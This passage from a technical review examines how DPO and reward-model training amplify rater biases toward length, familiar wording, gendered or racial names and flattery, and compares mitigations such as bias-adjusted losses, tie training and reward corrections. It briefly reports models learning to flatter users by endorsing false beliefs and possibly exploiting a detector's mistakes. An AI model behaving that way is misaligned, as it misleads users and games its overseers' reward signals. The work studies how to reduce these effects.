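| Imitation of chosen answers | 80 | 38 |
| DPO or reward-model RL, β = 0.5 | 85 | 42 |
| DPO or reward-model RL, β = 0.1 | 117 | 64 |
| DPO or reward-model RL, β = 0.05 | 156 | 91 |

Park and colleagues used the same three values of β, and a doubling in length is within the range predicted for the two smaller values. The match is rough because real lengths are skewed and the training answers came from other models. It still suggests that a weak lean toward longer answers, divided by a small β, can account for most of the growth in length.

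DPO's loss may have an additional effect. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimisation process is itself sensitive to length, and offers a proof. If so, DPO's outputs could exceed the lengths in the table, and the rater's bias would not be the only cause.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Long Way to Go* that RL with a reward model, in their case using PPO, also lengthens answers. They trained Llama-7B models on three datasets: WebGPT (questions answered at length, with human labels), Stack (technical questions, with labels from upvotes) and RLCD (conversations, with synthetic labels). In all three, the preferred answer was the longer one slightly more than half the time. The table gives average lengths in tokens.

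| Dataset | Before PPO | After PPO | After PPO with β tripled | Longest of 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 120 | 141 |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 250 | 249 |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 97 | 117 |

On WebGPT, raising β from 0.04 to 0.12 removed most of the growth in length, but it made little difference on the other two datasets. Stack answers were already close to the length limit before PPO, so they had little room to grow.

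The last column comes from drawing eight answers from the starting model and keeping the longest. Singhal and colleagues used it as a baseline, but it also sets a ceiling for imitation, because no reward model, however biased, can pick an answer longer than the longest of the eight. A model that perfectly copied best-of-8 picks for one round would average at most 141 tokens on WebGPT, well below PPO's 230. On RLCD the ceiling is above PPO's average, so imitation with a badly biased reward model could have produced longer answers than PPO did.

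Most of PPO's increase in reward on WebGPT and RLCD came from longer answers. Comparing answers of similar length from before and after training left only 2% of the increase on WebGPT and 27% on RLCD, but 53% on Stack.

They also ran PPO with a reward based only on length. A panel of simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. PPO with the learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. Even if the judges also like length, that can't fully explain these results. On WebGPT, the length-only model averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest-of-8 answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept PPO from padding answers with repetition, so it learned to write more descriptive ones.

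Neither study settles how imitation compares with the other methods on the same labels. Singhal and colleagues started from publicly available supervised models, which had not been trained on the chosen answers in these datasets. Park and colleagues report that a supervised model gave shorter answers than DPO, but it would be a fair imitation baseline only if it had been trained on the same chosen answers.

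### Familiar wording

A taste for familiar wording is harder to see, because it favours what the model would already write. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call it *typicality bias*. They connect it to older findings in psychology that people like what they have often seen and tend to believe text that is easy to read. They measure how typical an answer is by its log-probability under a model that has had no preference training, and write the raters' score as

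r(x,y) = true quality + α · log π_ref(y|x)

where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this score into the optimum for reward-model RL, which DPO shares, gives a trained model proportional to

π_ref(y|x)^γ · e^(true quality/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally good, training raises each one's probability to the power γ and rescales. This shifts probability from rare answers to common ones. γ grows as β shrinks.

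To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer that human raters had judged equally correct, and tested whether the more typical answer got the higher rating for helpfulness. It did, and α was 0.57 when they measured typicality with one language model and 0.65 with another. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, γ would be 6.7. A model that told three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time before training would then tell the first 97% of the time afterward.

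That probably overstates the effect on long answers. Zhang and colleagues measured log-likelihood per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over its tokens. If α applies to the per-token average, the exponent for a 100-token answer is 1 + 0.57/(0.1 × 100), or about 1.06. Any positive α still sharpens the distribution, but the measured bias may explain only a small part of the loss of variety in long answers.

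They also checked other preference datasets, sampling 2,500 pairs from each. The chosen answer was the more typical one 54% to 62% of the time, depending on the dataset and the model used to measure typicality. These pairs were not matched for correctness, so part of the preference for typical answers could be a preference for better ones.

If typicality bias reduces variety through preference training, most of the drop should come at that stage. Zhang and colleagues measured variety in poems by the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, scoring how much a model's answers to one prompt differed in meaning. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, made similar measurements for two 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 over 15 tasks. The table shows the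 variety left at each stage as a share of the base model's. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B | 46% | 24% |
| Olmo 3 Think | 38% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 62% | 39% |

In all three models, supervised fine-tuning removed more of the base model's variety than DPO did. But it came first, when there was more variety to lose, and it imitated other models' answers instead of answers that raters had chosen. Its effect depended heavily on those answers, and imitating a more varied set can add variety. Think learned from two teacher models. Instruct started from the supervised version of Think and learned from a wider range of sources, which raised its variety from 38% to 62% of the base model's.

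In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) tested this by fine-tuning four small models on people's survey answers and measuring how often two answers to the same question matched. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models' answers matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the survey respondents' did. With enough training data, all four models came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models began with less variety than people and others with more, and training moved both towards the human level. This fits the theory that imitation converges on whatever distribution it copies, including one that raters have already narrowed.

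The evidence on DPO is less consistent. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. In Olmo 3 Think, DPO hardly changed variety on average and slightly increased it on three maths and coding tasks. Karouzos and colleagues think this is because there was little variety left for DPO to remove.

Losing some of this variety was also an improvement, because base models give many different wrong answers. To account for this, Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop in variety remained, so most of it was real narrowing. On a set of Python problems, 38% remained.

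They also examined versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no supervised stage or DPO. These kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, even though reinforcement learning also makes low-scoring answers less likely. But when reinforcement learning came last in the Instruct model's training, that stage alone removed 37% of the base model's variety on grade-school maths, where one way of solving a problem usually dominates.

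## Which changes to training reduce the amplification, and at what cost?

A developer who wants less bias can optimise less, which also gives up some of the improvement, or try to remove only the bias. Optimising less is simpler because the developer doesn't have to identify the bias.

### Optimising less hard

In the earlier example where answers vary in both quality and flattery, raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers DPO's share of flattering answers from 98% to 60%, but also lowers its share of good answers from almost 100% to 80%. In Moya and colleagues' log-linear analysis, every learned weight is proportional to 1/β, so a larger β shrinks the wanted and unwanted weights by the same factor.

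Stopping early also reduces flattery and quality in nearly the same proportion. In this example, chosen answers are good about 30 percentage points more often than rejected ones and flattering about 8 points more often, so the model learns both from the start. The weight on flattery begins at 28% of the weight on quality and ends at 29% if training converges.

A third option is to add an imitation term to the contrastive loss:

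DPO loss − η · log π(y⁺|x)

Here η sets the weight on imitation. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu et al., 2024) gives a theoretical basis for combining DPO with imitation. It seeks the language model that does best against an adversarial reward model, one that fits the labels well but gives the language model's answers low scores. This discourages answers whose high scores are based on little evidence. The paper proves that the problem reduces to DPO plus imitation of a suitable set of answers, such as the chosen ones.

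Their example has three possible answers, A, B and C, worth 1, 0.5 and 0 points, and a single label that prefers A to B. DPO's loss is lowest whenever B has zero probability, so a model that gives A half the time and C half the time is optimal. With the imitation term, the optimum is to give A every time. Adjusting β can't achieve this, because it changes the size of each pair's gradient but not its direction.

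The shortfall in true quality shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of labels, as long as the data cover the kinds of answers a good model would give. But the proof assumes that raters' choices follow the true scores, so the guarantee applies to errors from scarce data, not to a bias that the raters share.

The imitation term still reduces flattery, mostly by limiting how far training moves the model. With β at 0.1 and η at 0.05, a log-linear model with one weight for quality and one for flattery gives 89% good answers and 61% flattering ones. Plain DPO with β raised until 89% of answers are good would flatter 65% of the time, so the term reduces flattery slightly more than a larger β does at the same quality.

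Liu and colleagues' method beat DPO on two chat benchmarks and made the probability of chosen answers fall much less, but they did not measure rater bias. Later results for methods with imitation terms are mixed. CPO still performed well when Vatsa and colleagues flipped labels in robot control, but SLiC-HF was about as easy to poison as DPO in Fu and colleagues' tests.

Soft Preference Learning has the same limitation as these three options because it weakens every preference. Losses that correct for randomly flipped labels are worse here because they can strengthen a bias that raters share.

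### Giving the bias its own term

*BA-DPO* (September 2026), short for bias-adjusted DPO, tries to separate the bias from everything else. The developer declares an attribute, such as flattery, and the loss becomes

−log σ( β · gap + θₖ · [ δ(y⁺) − δ(y⁻) ] )

where δ is 1 for an answer with the attribute and 0 for one without it. The number θₖ is rater k's bias, which training estimates alongside the language model.

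Suppose θ reaches 0.405 in the flattery example. At a gap of zero, a label favouring the flattering answer now has a weight of 0.4, and one favouring the plain answer has a weight of 0.6. Flattery wins 60% of mixed pairs, so the opposing pushes are 0.6 × 0.4 and 0.4 × 0.6, which cancel. The bias term accounts for the raters' lean, so these pairs don't train the model to flatter more. When both answers flatter or neither does, the term is zero and the pair trains the model as in ordinary DPO.

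The labels can't show how much of the lean is a mistake. If every rater's θ falls by 0.405 and the reward for flattery rises by 0.405, the formula predicts the same votes. The paper proves that the votes show only how raters differ from one another, so someone has to decide how much a shared preference should count. By default, training keeps the attribute about as common as it was in the reference model, which preserves any bias that model already had. A developer can instead set a target, such as 50%.

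The main test used UltraFeedback answers that ended with a signature. Each first name signalled a gender and a race, and the reference model used names from each group about equally often. Sixty simulated raters voted on the pairs. On average, they favoured women's names and names associated with Black people by about one point each, though a third of the raters had the opposite racial bias. The table shows the probability of each kind of name after training, averaged over three runs.

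| Method | Woman's name, 0.5B model | Black-associated name, 0.5B model | Woman's name, 8B model | Black-associated name, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49.8% | 51.7% | 46.5% | 52.1% |
| DPO | 96.4% | 99.1% | 96.7% | 98.6% |
| BA-DPO, one shared θ per attribute | 54.9% | 60.8% | 49.2% | 55.5% |
| Group-DRO | 92.7% | 94.1% | 94.5% | 90.4% |

BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of DPO's shift. A reward model scored the two methods' answers almost equally when the signatures were left out, at −2.66 and −2.63 for the smaller model and 1.41 and 1.43 for the larger one. BA-DPO also stayed closer to the reference model. This is strong evidence that a contrastive method can keep its gains without the bias, at least when the developer knows exactly what to declare and the bias has the form the method assumes.

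### Why modelling disagreement doesn't help

Group-DRO, a method designed for cases where groups of raters disagree, gives more weight to the groups that the model serves badly. It removed only 4% to 18% of the shift. If every group likes the same names, a model that overuses those names doesn't serve any group worse than the others, so reweighting the groups doesn't correct the overuse.

Another method, EM-DPO, sorts raters into hidden types and trains a separate model for each. In the test on the smaller model, it put 54 to 58 of the 60 raters into one type and left the preference for women's names near its level under DPO. It reduced the preference for Black-associated names by 61%, but partly because it mixed in a model with the opposite bias.

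These methods also miss a shared bias for a more general reason. A language model never sees who will rate its answer, so it can't learn one rater's quirks as such. It can learn only what the raters have in common, which methods for disagreement don't correct. Consistent with this, *BA-DPO* predicted individual votes well by estimating how each rater deviates from the average, but it produced almost the same language model as a single shared θ did.

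### Length with real raters

The researchers also tested BA-DPO on MultiPref, which contains 30,847 judgements by 227 identified people. When one answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, people preferred the longer one about 73% of the time. The comparison included two corrections for length bias. R-DPO, from Park and colleagues, adds a length penalty, and SamPO samples tokens so that longer answers don't have an advantage in the loss.

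The *held-out gap* in the table is the model's accuracy at predicting raters' choices on new pairs that differ in length, minus its accuracy on new pairs that don't. A model that has learned the raters' preference for longer outputs should have a large positive gap.

| Method | Tokens, 0.5B model | Gap in points, 0.5B model | Tokens, 8B model | Gap in points, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 289 | n/a | 310 | n/a |
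| DPO | 385 | 12.6 | 378 | 9.5 |
| BA-DPO, one shared θ | 341 | 1.9 | 344 | 3.4 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −4.0 | 317 | −3.8 |
| SamPO | 421 | 8.8 | 383 | 6.1 |
| Group-DRO | 390 | 12.2 | 381 | 9.7 |

The reference model had already learned to imitate the majority's chosen answers, so DPO added length beyond what imitation produced. BA-DPO removed about half of that added length. R-DPO removed 77% to 89%, but the researchers conclude from its negative gap that it reversed the bias and favours short answers.

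That conclusion may be unfair to R-DPO. Suppose the better answer always leads by one point and is longer half the time. A model with no length bias would always pick the better answer. Raters with this taste for length would agree with the model on 69% of the pairs that differ in length and 73% of the pairs that don't, a gap of −4 points. A gap of zero could therefore mean that some length bias remains.

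It is also unclear how much these changes reduce quality. For the 8B model, the judge's score fell from 6.5 with DPO to 6.1 with BA-DPO and 5.7 with R-DPO, but the judge ranked all the methods in order of answer length. Some longer answers are better, and the experiment has no independent measure of how long answers should be.

### Adding ties

To reduce the amplification, Moya and colleagues change the training data but not the loss. They add *ties*, pairs of equally good answers that differ in a spurious feature, and choose at random which answer to label as preferred. Half of the labels favour each side, so any preference for the feature raises the loss on ties. Because the answers in a tie are equally good, ties don't directly weaken the preference for quality.

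When β is small, it takes many ties to reduce the amplification. In the original flattery example, with β at 0.1, adding one tie for every mixed pair lowers flattery's share of the labels from 60% to 55%, but the model still flatters 88% of the time. It would take nine ties per mixed pair to bring the model down to 60%.

In the hotel experiment described earlier, ties raised accuracy from 74% to 83% when the irrelevant details no longer correlated with quality, and from 64% to 87% when the correlation was reversed. Accuracy on data like the training data stayed at 92%.

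*Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026) studies which ties are worth adding. Training on a tie has no effect if the model already gives both answers equal scores. The simplest selection rule is to train a model without ties, use it to score both answers in each candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest score differences. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 500 ties, this raised accuracy on reversed hotel data to 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for randomly selected ties. In a second task, the safer answer usually had more emojis in training and fewer in testing. Accuracy there was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

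Both tasks used made-up features that a program could add or remove. Real ties are harder to find. If biased raters decide which answers are equal, they may rate a flattering answer as equal to a slightly better plain one, and training on that tie will teach the model that flattery makes up for lower quality. In the comments on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a forum post about the method, one participant explains that ties can't improve on the judgement used to find them. But if careful experts pick the ties, training can weaken any spurious feature that differs within the pairs, including features that nobody has named.

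Yamamoto and Kawahara's method cancels only the average stylistic difference between chosen and rejected answers. If style also correlates with factual accuracy, some of the bias can return through that correlation. To prevent this, they rely on limiting how far training goes.

### Correcting the reward

A developer can also correct the reward model before using it to train the language model. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (December 2025) adds a small network that predicts, from the reward model's internal representation, which of two answers has the unwanted feature. Training penalises the reward model when the prediction is correct. In the test with planted formats, this lowered the preference for bold text from 89.0% to 51.2% and for lists from 92.5% to 52.0%. Accuracy fell by 5 points in one category of a general benchmark and rose by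 6 to 9 points in the other three.

The method was less effective against ordinary length bias, where the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.53 to 0.47. A DPO version added the penalty to DPO's loss instead of relabelling the data. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the win rate rose from 44.1% to 49.1% and the average length fell from 701 to 685 tokens.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, relabeled data for DPO. Their method, CIRM, finds neurons in a trained reward model whose activity tracks five features, including length, bold text and exclamation marks. It then sets those neurons, less than 2% of the total, to their median values. For each of 60,000 prompts, they used the corrected reward model to select the best of five answers as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. The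 table shows Llama-3-8B-Instruct's results on AlpacaEval 2 with a 2-billion-parameter reward model.

| Reward model | Length-adjusted win rate | Plain win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 26.1% | 32.1% | 1,968 |
| Uncorrected | 37.5% | 47.5% | 2,193 |
| With a length penalty | 44.5% | 40.2% | 1,571 |
| With CIRM | 41.9% | 50.1% | 2,201 |

Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that CIRM improved both win rates, while the length penalty improved one and lowered the other. But CIRM didn't make the answers shorter. Its labels seem to have been better for other reasons, so the higher win rates are weak evidence that the method reduces length bias in the trained model. With Gemma-2-9B and the same reward model, CIRM slightly lowered the plain win rate.

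Shapira and colleagues propose a smaller correction for flattery, which subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. In the notation used earlier, the penalty is

λ = β · log( m₁ / m₀ )

or zero if that is negative. In the flattery example it comes to 0.405 points, exactly the raters' lean, and the model keeps flattering half the time. Among the agreeing answers, the better ones gain on the worse ones just as they would have without the penalty, and the same is true among the correcting answers. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that don't agree more often than the reference model, this one is closest to the model that ordinary training would produce.

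The right penalty can depend on β. In the earlier example where agreeing is sometimes dangerous, the right penalty is 0.30 when β is 1 and 0.39 when β is 0.1. The method also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and the language model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N, but they haven't trained a model with their own version.

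### When the pressure moves to another bias

BA-DPO, length penalties, the agreement penalty and both reward-model corrections require the developer to name the bias in advance and measure it in each answer. Using ties can avoid this requirement if a careful judge identifies them. Changing β, stopping early and adding an imitation term do not require it either, but none of these methods distinguishes a bias from a good preference.

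Correcting for one named bias leaves the others in place. When the BA-DPO researchers declared only one of the two name attributes, the method removed only part of that attribute's bias and left the other attribute's bias in the model. R-DPO at its published strength shortened MultiPref answers to 138 tokens but raised the share with Markdown formatting to 70%, compared with 62% for DPO.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues call this shift from one bias to another *bias substitution* (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026). They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. The strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens, but it also raised the model's stated confidence from 80% to 84% and lowered its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

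Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already score poorly. This may be incomplete, because confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15. The penalty may also have removed text that helped the model answer correctly. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have called the correction a success.

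They prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can't rule out harm to the language model trained with it, even if the test includes the answers' true quality. The same reward model and correction can help one language model and harm another while every score on the fixed test stays the same, because training moves each model towards different answers. In one of their experiments, a published length correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. When they used the corrected reward models to pick answers to maths problems, one of them lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

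They recommend running best-of-N or a short round of RL with the corrected reward, starting from at least two different language models, and measuring true quality along with length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to show that a correction had removed a bias without creating another. Even their test can detect a replacement bias only if it involves a feature the developer measures.
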